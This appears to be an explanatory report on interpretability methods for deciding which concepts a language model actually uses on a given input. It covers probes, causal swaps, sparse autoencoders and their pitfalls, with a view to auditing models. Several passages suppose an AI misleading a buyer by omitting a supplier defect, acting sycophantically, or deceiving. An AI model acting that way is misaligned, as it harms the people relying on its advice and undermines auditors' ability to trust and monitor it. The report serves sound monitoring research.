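# Active concepts in language models: deciding which concepts a model uses on a given input

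## Encoded, present and used: three different questions about a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. By training on large amounts of text, it learns to represent many concepts, which are properties or things that vary from one input to another, such as the language of a passage or the animal a sentence describes. Most of these concepts play no part in processing any given input. An active concept is one that the model represents on the given input and also uses to produce the output under study, though researchers have competing definitions, some of them less demanding. Finding active concepts is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by examining their internal computations.

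Researchers can inspect every number that a model computes, and from those numbers they can often work out a text's topic or language. But the numbers also carry information that has no effect on the model's answer. So showing that a model used a concept takes different evidence from finding that concept inside the model.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to the vector at each token position. The attention block collects information from that position and from earlier ones, and adds the result. The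 feedforward block then transforms the vector at that position alone, and adds what comes out. If x is the vector that enters the layer, then

m = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = m + feedforward(m)

and x′ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

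The running total at each position is called the residual stream, a name that comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. The layers pass information to one another through it. For example, layer 40 can use something that layer 12 added. What a layer has added stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a result can remain long after the last computation that needed it.

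An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. If each word counts as one token, GPT-3 computes more than a thousand activations for an eleven-word prompt, one for each word at each layer. A claim that a concept is "in" the model on some input therefore needs to specify the layer and token position, because the concept may appear at one word and not at the next, or in the middle layers and not in the early ones.

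### Concepts as directions

Researchers now usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations. The individual numbers in an activation mostly don't stand for one concept each, since single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An activation of ten thousand numbers is a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can involve all ten thousand numbers at once. Word vectors are the classic illustration. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if a step in one fixed direction changed the gender and kept the royalty.

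Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a sum:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

Here h(x) is the activation on input x, each w is the direction of one property, and each ρ(x) is the degree to which the input has that property. We can read off a property by taking the inner product of the activation with a direction, that is, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A unit in the next layer starts with a weighted sum of this kind, so a later layer can pick out the property in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to favour directions.

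A concept such as "the animal in question" can take many values, and each value may have its own direction. "The concept spider" is shorthand for that concept having the value spider. Not every concept fits this scheme. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), some meaningful properties have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a funder's guide to research areas in AI safety, cites weak evidence that language models have some nonlinear representations.

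### Superposition

A space of ten thousand dimensions has at most ten thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a model could use far more concepts than that. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, so a reading along one concept's direction also picks up small contributions from other concepts that are present.

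For example, suppose the concepts spider, cello and treaty have directions of length 1 that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the input involves only a spider, the activation lies along the spider direction, and the readings are 1 for spider and −½ for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right values. If a spider and a cello occur together, both read ½ and treaty reads −1, so the same rule identifies the right pair, but at half strength. If all three occur equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this input from one that involves none of them.

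The scheme is therefore useful only if concepts seldom occur together, which is the case in language. Elhage and colleagues observe in the 2022 paper, for example, that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. They trained small networks to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important properties when the properties were common, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, but several of the main methods for reading concepts out of activations assume it.

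High dimensions make the bargain much better than a plane does. A formula that Shi and colleagues give, the Welch bound, sets a floor under the worst overlap between any two of d directions in m dimensions:

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For a million directions in ten thousand dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least about 0.01, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If each of a million concepts occurred on one token in a hundred thousand, an average token would involve ten of them. If no overlap exceeded that minimum, ten concepts of equal strength would change the reading of any other concept by at most a tenth of that strength.

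On this view, a model can store a million concepts only because nearly all of them are absent at any moment. The view also implies that a faint reading of "spider" is poor evidence that the spider concept is present, since a different concept may have produced the reading.

### One prompt, three sets

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is 8. The obvious way to reach it is to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

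A model's encoded concepts are all those it has learned to represent on at least one input. This set depends only on the model. The present concepts are those whose values can be read from the model's activations on this prompt, so this set changes with the prompt. The active concepts are the present concepts that the model uses to produce the output under study, here the preference for 8 over other numbers. The active set also depends on which aspect of the output is being studied, so it may change even when the prompt and every activation stay the same.

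It is easy to find concepts that are encoded but not present. For example, a model that can explain how to tune a cello has encoded cellos, but on the spider prompt, information about cellos may not be readable at any layer or token position. An inventory of everything the model has learned would list both cellos and spiders, without showing that only spiders are relevant to this prompt.

We can't determine the other two sets from the words of the prompt alone either. The concept of a spider may be active even though the word isn't in the prompt, because the model can infer it from "animal", "spins" and "webs" and write the result into the residual stream. In the prompt "My cello teacher wants to know the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, which is", the concept of a cello is almost certainly present because the word appears, but the answer is 8 with or without it.

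The harder distinction is between present and used. Suppose two models both answer 8. The first works in two steps, inferring the spider and then using that inference in later layers to look up the number of legs. The second was trained on many copies of this exact sentence in a collection of quiz questions, and it goes straight from the wording to the number. Webs strongly suggest spiders, so the memorising model may represent a spider too, perhaps because a following sentence often mentions one. A researcher reading the activations would then find "spider" in both models, although the concept is active only in the two-step model. Changing the spider representation itself would distinguish them, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

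Inspecting an activation alone cannot show which concepts a model uses, because that also depends on what the later layers compute from it. Suppose an activation had two numbers. The first is +1 if the animal is a spider and −1 if it is an ant; the second is +1 if the prompt is in English and −1 if it is in French. Suppose also that the later layers compute the lead of "8" over "6" as three times the first number plus zero times the second. An English prompt about a spider gives the activation (1, 1), a French one gives (1, −1), and the lead is 3 both times. Anyone can read the language from the second number without error, but the language has no effect on this lead because the later layers give that number a weight of zero. If the output under study were the choice between "eight" and "huit", the later layers could well give the second number a large weight, and the language would then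 be active on the same activation.

We should expect a typical activation to contain much information that a particular answer does not use. The model uses the vector at a given word to predict the next token, but attention also makes that vector available to every later position, so it can be useful for the vector to hold information that only a later word will need. The residual stream also keeps whatever no layer removes.

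Whether a concept counts as present depends partly on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues describe a network that stores two independent yes-or-no properties in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each property occurs 1 per cent of the time, a rule that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each property, while the best purely linear rule recovers no more than half. A poor linear reading is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. A method can also find a concept that the model never computed. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept's value from activations, and a powerful enough probe can work out the concept from other information in them. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a probe that detects an attempt to trick a model out of its safety training, whether or not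 the model represents the attempt as such. Active concepts are a subset of present ones, and present concepts a subset of encoded ones, only if the method is too simple to work out concepts that the model did not.

Papers use different terms to distinguish concepts that are present from concepts that are used. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) treats the distinction between what a model has "encoded" and what it uses as well known. In that paper, "encoded" means readable from the representations, which this report calls "present". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network only represents from information that later computation uses. They write that success in reading a variable "leaves open whether and where that information enters the computation". *Causality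 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects, also reports the reverse: part of a network can affect the output even where a probe reads little from it. So neither a successful probe nor a failed one shows whether the model used a concept.

For people who audit models, the active set is usually the one that matters. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of the field's goals, and they distinguish why a model made a particular decision from how it solves a general class of problems. Any model that has learned from novels and court reports has encoded the concept of deception, for example, so an auditor learns almost nothing from finding it in a catalogue of the model's knowledge. Its presence on a given input isn't alarming in itself either, because a model that summarises a fraud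 trial ought to represent deception, and the summary may still be honest. But if a model recommends a supplier and leaves out a defect it found in the supplier's records, the auditor needs to know whether the omission came from a representation of misleading the buyer or from a judgement that the defect was trivial. Both ideas may be readable from the activations, and the recommendation would look the same in either case.

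## Definitions of an active concept

To list the concepts active on a prompt, an auditor must first decide what counts as active. Researchers can choose from at least five tests, and a concept can pass one and fail another. The table states each test for one value of a concept, such as "spider".

| Definition | The value is active on an input if | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | people who read the input under fixed instructions agree that it involves that value | the annotators say no, or disagree with one another |
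| Decoding | a probe of an agreed kind, trained on other inputs, reads that value from the activations | no such probe beats guessing on new inputs, or a good one reads a different value here |
| Firing | the dictionary feature for that value is above a set threshold | the feature is below the threshold, or turns out to stand for something else |
| Causal | replacing that value inside the model changes the output as predicted beforehand | the output stays the same, or changes in some other way |
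| Availability | the model can report the value if asked, and many different computations draw on the same representation | the model can't report it, or only one kind of computation draws on it |

Annotators asked which animal the spider prompt describes would probably agree that it is a spider. If the same people were asked which concepts the text mentions, they might list only animals, webs and legs. Either way they are judging the text, so their answers would be the same for Claude as for a network with random weights. Annotation can therefore supply labels for the other tests, but it can't show what a particular model is doing.

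The decoding definition needs a limit on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a very mild assumption, the vectors a model computes for words in context carry as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. An unlimited probe could therefore find "spider" in an early layer, before the model had inferred it, by solving the riddle itself. The paper still recommends using the best possible probe, which makes sense for measuring information. To find out what the model has inferred, we need a weaker probe, and researchers typically use a linear one. A linear probe trained on other descriptions, such as "the animal that barks", might well detect "spider" both in the model that works in two steps and in the one that memorised the sentence.

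Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which only about 100 were above zero at a time. The firing definition thus gives a short list of features without anyone choosing the candidates in advance, but those features are hard to name. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge must be sensitive, firing when the bridge comes up, and specific, reaching its highest values only then. A feature that fires on the spider prompt might stand for spiders, arachnids or silk, and we'd have to look at other inputs to know which.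 A concept the model is using can also be missing from the list because the dictionary has no feature for it. Chalmers notes that only just over half of London's 32 boroughs had features of their own, and a model can surely represent a borough that the dictionary lacks.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a representation that merely reflects a decision to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The causal definition excludes such representations. "Spider" meets the definition in Claude, because swapping it for "ant" made Claude give the number of legs an ant has, but it would not meet the definition in the memorising model.

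Availability is a stricter standard from neuroscience. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call information globally available when its owner can talk about it, keep it in mind and apply it to any problem. For "spider" to qualify, the model would have to be able to name the animal if asked and use the same representation to answer questions about its eyes or its prey. A model can use a concept that fails this test. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model continued a passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, but the word "adjective" was missing from the readings of what it was disposed to say.

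For the auditor, the causal definition is the best of the five, provided that the concept is also present. Annotation, decoding and firing all include concepts that made no difference to the recommendation. Availability would exclude a bias that shaped the recommendation but the model couldn't report, and an auditor would want to know about such a bias.

### What a claim of use must specify

The claim "the model uses the concept of a spider on this prompt" is incomplete unless it specifies where in the model, for which aspect of the output, and compared with what.

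The place matters because a representation has to form before anything can use it. At the first word, "The", no layer can represent the spider because nothing so far suggests one. By the last few layers, the model may already have computed the number of legs, so changing the animal there would be too late to affect the answer. The output matters because the animal affects whether the model gives 8 a higher probability than 6, but probably not whether it writes "8" or "eight".

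People most easily forget that the result of replacing a concept depends on the alternative chosen. If the question is how many legs a spider has, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer, but replacing it with "scorpion" should not, because scorpions also have eight legs. A researcher who tried only scorpions would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the animal.

A definition that includes all of these needs some symbols. Let x be the input and s a layer and token position, with activation h. Let Z be the concept, z its value on this input, and z′ the alternative. Let F be a number computed from the model's output, such as the score of "8" minus the score of "6". Finally, let E be an edit that changes the value of Z in h from z to z′ and leaves everything else in h alone. The effect of the edit is

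Δ = F(x) − F(x, with E(h) in place of h at s)

The value z is active on x at s, for the output F and relative to z′, if

1. a probe of an agreed kind, trained on other inputs, reads z from h; and
2. Δ has the sign predicted beforehand and is larger in size than a threshold ε.

In the earlier example, the activation has two numbers, and the lead of "8" over "6" is three times the animal number plus zero times the language number. Changing spider (+1) to ant (−1) moves the lead from 3 to −3, so Δ is 6. Changing English to French gives a Δ of 0. If we instead erase the animal by setting its number to zero, the lead falls only to 0, and Δ is 3. The model is the same in both cases, but swapping the animal has twice the effect of erasing it, so a figure for how much a concept matters means little unless we also report the alternative.

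Both conditions are necessary. The memorising model can meet the first without the second. A model can also meet only the second, when an edit forces a concept on it that it wasn't using. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then said that it was the bridge. The feature clearly can affect the answer to that question, but Claude's ordinary reply, that it has no physical form, gives no reason to think that it was using the bridge concept.

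### Information, use and error

Philosophers have asked for longer than interpretability researchers what makes an internal state stand for something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into tests for language models. She proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations bear information about the property.
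- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding applies the information criterion to a whole set of activations, one for each input in a task. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activation and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. A single activation considered alone leaves no uncertainty to reduce. We can read "spider" from one activation only with a rule that we learned from others, which is why the first condition above mentions other inputs.

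The use criterion calls for an edit that makes the property harder to read and disturbs nothing else. The trouble is that nobody knows how the later layers decode the property. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for them. She admits only successful probes of a plausible kind, for instance linear and no larger than they need to be, and she requires that the edit a satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every such probe g for the property

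D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every such probe g′ for any other property

H now measures how evenly a probe spreads probability over the possible values, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the edit changes the probe's predictions. So after the edit, every probe for the animal must be less certain than before, and probes for everything else must predict roughly what they did. Nobody can check every probe and every property, and Harding treats this as an ideal that real experiments approach by training several probes and controlling for properties that could plausibly explain the behaviour.

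The output must then get worse "in an expected way". Harding gives an example from a referee in which a model continues "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If an edit that removes the distinction between singular and plural leaves the two at 50 per cent each, it shows that the model was using that distinction. If the edit instead leads to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were", the model may be doing worse at its task, but it still favours the singular verb.

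The third criterion is that a representation can be mistaken, which separates it from a mere correlate. Smoke carries information about fire, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, but it can't be mistaken about fire. If an internal state stands for whatever causes it, then it can't be mistaken either, because anything that causes it is part of what it stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) identifies this as the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised, and holds that any theory of representation has to deal with it.

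A variant of the spider prompt shows the difficulty. Webspinners are small, six-legged insects that spin silk. A model might complete "The number of legs on a webspinner is" with 8 while a probe reads "spider" from its activations. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "spider or webspinner", and the model has represented the animal correctly. But the later layers still produced the number of legs a spider has. If replacing "spider" with "insect" in the activations corrects the answer to 6, we have good reason to say that the state represented "spider" and was wrong. In Harding's test for misrepresentation, we likewise set the property to its true value, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output improves as expected. If no later computation treated the state as representing a spider, there would be no error to correct. The probe's reading would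 be high for both animals, and we would have no basis for choosing between calling the state a silk detector and calling it a faulty spider detector.

Other philosophers explain error in terms of a state's function, which the state can fail to perform, just as a heart can fail to pump. Beckmann and Queloz report the argument that training is a form of selection and therefore gives a model's states functions.

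*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the list, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also avoids tying representation to a particular task. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content must allow for error, but he doesn't think the possibility of error helps determine content. This dispute matters less for deciding which concepts are active, because a successful swap produces a misrepresentation on demand. After the swap, the model treats a prompt about a spider as one about an ant. Any value that passes the causal test is therefore one the model could have got wrong.

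### From concepts to judgements

Philosophers also distinguish dispositional states from occurrent ones. A woman who is asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. If she wakes up and judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is occurrent. Chalmers says that in a neural network, dispositional attitudes would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. A model's knowledge that spiders have eight legs is thus always in the weights, but it becomes a judgement only on some prompts. This distinction separates encoded concepts from present ones, but not present concepts from used ones, since a judgement could occur in the activations and still make no difference to the answer.

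Chalmers argues that even a perfect list of active concepts would leave out too much. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has begun is different from having the goal of starting one. In the supplier case, the auditor can't tell from the concept alone whether "misleading the buyer" is active because the model intends to do it or because the model has decided that it mustn't.

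Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, a system that would record a model's propositional attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain move will win, and the goal of making that move. A log for the spider prompt might contain the judgements that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs. A full log could be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so he suggests restricting it to occurrent attitudes. He also describes reason logging, which would link each attitude to any earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. The auditor could use those links to find out why the model left out the defect.

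Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders could already support a simpler log of features, but not every feature in it would be a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet's "sycophancy" feature fires when the model is being sycophantic, but the model may not be thinking about sycophancy, just as people can flatter without thinking about flattery.

Beliefs call for extra standards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider what it would take for a model to mark statements internally as true or false. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree:

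- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on matters where we expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: a statement and its negation get opposite marks, and rephrasing a statement leaves its mark unchanged.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks, in the way one relies on beliefs, to decide what to output.

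Accuracy alone is too weak a test because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect a model's beliefs. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had therefore detected something other than the model's view of what is true.

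Their use requirement is also harder to test than the spider swap, where we know what a model that takes the animal for an ant should answer. If we push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, we might expect the model to stop recommending an umbrella for the rain, but only if it is trying to give good advice. A model trying to deceive would also rely on its beliefs, but would use them differently. To test whether a belief is active, we therefore have to guess the model's aims before we can predict what it will do.

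### Present without being used

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) built tests in which a concept's presence in a network did not mean the network used it. They based the tests on Fodor's criteria for concepts, which include that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes of thought. They tested five image networks, not language models, on 18 invented classes of picture. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, had smooth ovals in a horizontal layout.

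The networks passed three of the four tests:

- Grounding: changing a picture's shape, layout or edges should change the label accordingly. The networks were right about 98 per cent of the time.
- Types: a probe that learns "horizontal" from some classes should recognise it in classes it hasn't seen. Accuracy was around 75 per cent when the probe had met each concept in a single class, and higher when it had met more.
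- Modularity: removing one concept from the activations should leave the others readable. It mostly did.

The last test was causal. The researchers removed layout, which should have made a network confuse classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed this test because they still recognised layout far more often than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The probes could no longer detect layout, but the classifier that chose the label didn't depend on the information they had used. It may have relied on a separate representation of "dax" as a whole.

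The experiment shows that a concept can be readable, reusable and separable from its neighbours without the classifier depending on the part of the activation where the probes find it. It doesn't show that these networks had no concepts that acted as causes, because the removal method erased only the most prominent linear trace of each concept. When Lovering and Pavlick ran the method for longer, it damaged all the concepts together, and they say they can't tell whether the representations are flawed or the removal failed.

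Hu and colleagues argue that this problem affects the whole field of interpretability, which has many tools for finding things inside networks but no general logic for getting from a finding to a claim about mechanism. They distinguish represented information from "computationally implicated" information, which later stages use, and illustrate the difference with an example from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object that a person sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Hu and colleagues propose selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected, which is the second condition of the definition above.

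They also warn against reading too much into the size of an effect. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect overstates the region's own role. In language models, an effect can instead understate a component's role, because when researchers disable some attention heads, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. Δ therefore mixes the concept's normal contribution with the rest of the model's response to the edit. It can even be near zero for a concept that the model uses, if a second concept carries the same information and takes over.

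### Whether use has a boundary

One objection to the threshold ε is that nearly every direction in a model's activations has some effect on nearly every output, so either every concept present counts as active or the choice of ε is arbitrary.

The premise is correct, and we can estimate how large these stray effects are. A small edit to the activation changes F fastest in one particular direction. An edit of the same length in another direction has an effect proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is zero only at exactly 90 degrees. In n dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√n. With ten thousand dimensions that is 0.01, so a random edit has about one hundredth of the largest possible effect. Superposition adds to the problem, because the direction for "cello" probably overlaps slightly with the one for "spider". If ε were zero,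 "cello" would count as active on the spider prompt.

The same calculation suggests where to set the threshold, ε. Harding recommends random edits of the same size as a baseline for judging how much an intervention has disturbed other properties, and this baseline works equally well for judging its effect on the output. If swapping the animal moves the lead by 6 and random edits of the same size rarely move it by more than 0.1, the exact value of ε matters little. Some cases will fall closer to the threshold. Harding accepts this and says that where we set it depends on what we want to explain.

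Comparing concepts helps with the closer cases. In the prompt about the cello teacher, we can swap "cello" for "violin" and "spider" for "ant", with edits of equal size at the same places, and compare how much each swap changes the same lead. We can then say that the answer depends far more on the animal than on the instrument without setting a threshold.

The best way to show that a result isn't due to many small stray effects is to predict which answer each edit will produce. A strong enough random edit might well stop the model from answering 8, but there is no reason for it to produce 6. Replacing "spider" with "ant", "dog" or "snake" should change the leg count to 6, 4 or 0. If each edit instead produced a random digit, all three predictions would be correct one time in a thousand.

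Some evidence suggests that presence, at least, is less gradual than the objection implies. Dehaene and colleagues report later analyses of Claude in which the early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. But these results concern which concepts become available to the rest of the model, and a fully present concept can still contribute little to an answer.

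A model can use a concept to different degrees, and the degree sometimes matters. For example, a model could both work out the spider and remember the quiz question, and both could add to the lead of "8". Swapping in "ant" might then cut the lead from 3 to 1 but leave the answer at 8. The animal is active for the lead, because the swap changes the lead much more than random edits do, but it is not active for the choice of answer. An experimenter who recorded only the final answer would report that the model didn't use the spider.

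## Reading candidate concepts from activations

Before replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a model, an experimenter has to think of testing "spider". That is easy with the spider prompt, which is a riddle with a known answer. In the supplier case, the auditor may not know which concepts to test, and the model has encoded too many to test them all. Several methods therefore use an activation to produce a list of candidate concepts, though these lists often differ between methods.

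### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activation, ĥ. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D f + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the matrix W_D is the direction of one feature, so apart from the constant b_D, ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training adjusts the matrices and constants over a large collection of activations to minimise

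‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of W_D have a fixed length because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the columns.

Other autoencoders enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses JumpReLU.

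Whether a feature fires therefore depends partly on the rule. Under TopK, the same number of features fires on every token, no matter how much the model represents there. JumpReLU's thresholds come from training the network to reconstruct activations with few features, so they need not match the point at which a concept becomes present. The researcher also chooses roughly how many features fire at once. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries in which this number ranged from 20 to 1,000.

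The features come without names. Usually a language model reads passages on which a feature fires and proposes a description. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the model then uses its description to predict which passages in a new set will make the feature fire. The description's score is the share of correct predictions. The new set mixes passages on which the feature fires with random ones. Random text seldom mentions scorpions, so such a test could give the descriptions "spiders" and "arachnids" nearly the same score.

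In an older test, a model uses a feature's description to predict the feature's value at every token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that when researchers applied this test to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Single neurons are harder to describe than autoencoder features, but Feldhus and Kopf raise two problems that apply to both. Models tend to write descriptions that are too broad, and a high score may reflect the judging model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description. These tests also cover only what makes a feature fire, not how it affects the output.

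Feldhus and Kopf also cite results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. An auditor who already has a concept in mind is probably better off training a probe for it. Autoencoders are more useful for finding candidate concepts that nobody had thought of.

### When a concept is present but its feature is silent

A larger dictionary often divides a general feature into specific ones, which is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no general punctuation feature. If the model's later layers respond to punctuation in general, the list of candidates contains three narrower versions of the concept they use but not the concept itself.

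Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary still has a general feature, but that feature is zero on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation on a passage about spiders is the sum of an "animal" direction and a "spider" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A dictionary with a feature for each direction rebuilds the activation with two values of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. In a second dictionary, the spider feature could point halfway between the two directions. That feature rebuilds the activation alone, with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ, while the animal feature stays at zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second dictionary has the lower loss. A researcher who checked the second dictionary's animal feature on this passage would find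 a value of zero and might conclude that the model hadn't represented an animal.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) counts any such gap as absorption if its probability is above zero. To measure the size of these gaps, researchers need an independent sign that the concept is present. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes Karvonen and colleagues' method, in which the concept is a word's first letter. They train a probe to recognise the letter and identify the features that best match it. Then they look for words on which the probe is right but those features don't fire. If another feature fires on such a word and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, they count it as having absorbed the letter. They describe the typical result as a "starts with S" feature that fires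 on 95 per cent of the words it should and misses the rest for no apparent reason.

Small dictionaries have a different problem, because a single feature can mix a general property with a specific one. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an experiment on artificial data in which the specific property occurred in a fifth of the cases that had the general one. An autoencoder with only one feature should have learned the general property, but it learned a mixture whose cosine with the specific property was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one. An "animal" feature from a small dictionary might likewise include a little of "dog" and give higher readings for dogs than for spiders. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because a second feature in the same experiment would have led to absorption.

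Better reconstruction doesn't reliably help either. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn a series of nested dictionaries, were slightly worse than the others at reconstruction but had the best scores for absorption, and their lead in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. In the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary could have one feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single feature, but we would learn nothing from the list of active features.

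Real dictionaries also leave part of the activation unexplained. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* writes the activation as h = ĥ + e, where the error term e is whatever the features fail to rebuild. Researchers often judge how much this matters by running the model with ĥ in place of h and calculating

loss recovered = (L_ĥ − L₀) / (L_h − L₀)

L is the model's average loss in predicting the next token when it runs on the reconstruction (L_ĥ), on zeros (L₀) or on the true activation (L_h). The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because setting an activation to zero raises the loss so much. If the three losses are 2.5, 12 and 2, the score is 95 per cent, yet the increase in loss from 2 to 2.5 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 40 per cent. So e contains information that the model uses to predict the next token but that has no feature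 or name.

Finally, the list of candidate concepts depends on the training run. An autoencoder starts from random numbers, and its loss doesn't guarantee a single best dictionary. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists random seeds among the causes of unstable concept representations. An auditor who finds a "concealment" feature in one dictionary should therefore check whether it also appears in a second dictionary trained on the same activations with a different random seed.

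### Only the strongest readings are reliable

Readings of a concept are noisy even without a learned dictionary. Goldberg and colleagues used texts and images in which people had marked the parts that involve a concept, such as joy. They scored each token by the inner product of its activation with the concept's direction. Many tokens in a passage marked as joyful scored no higher than tokens from passages without joy. In one set of images, only about 40 per cent of the tokens within a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it, even at the best layer.

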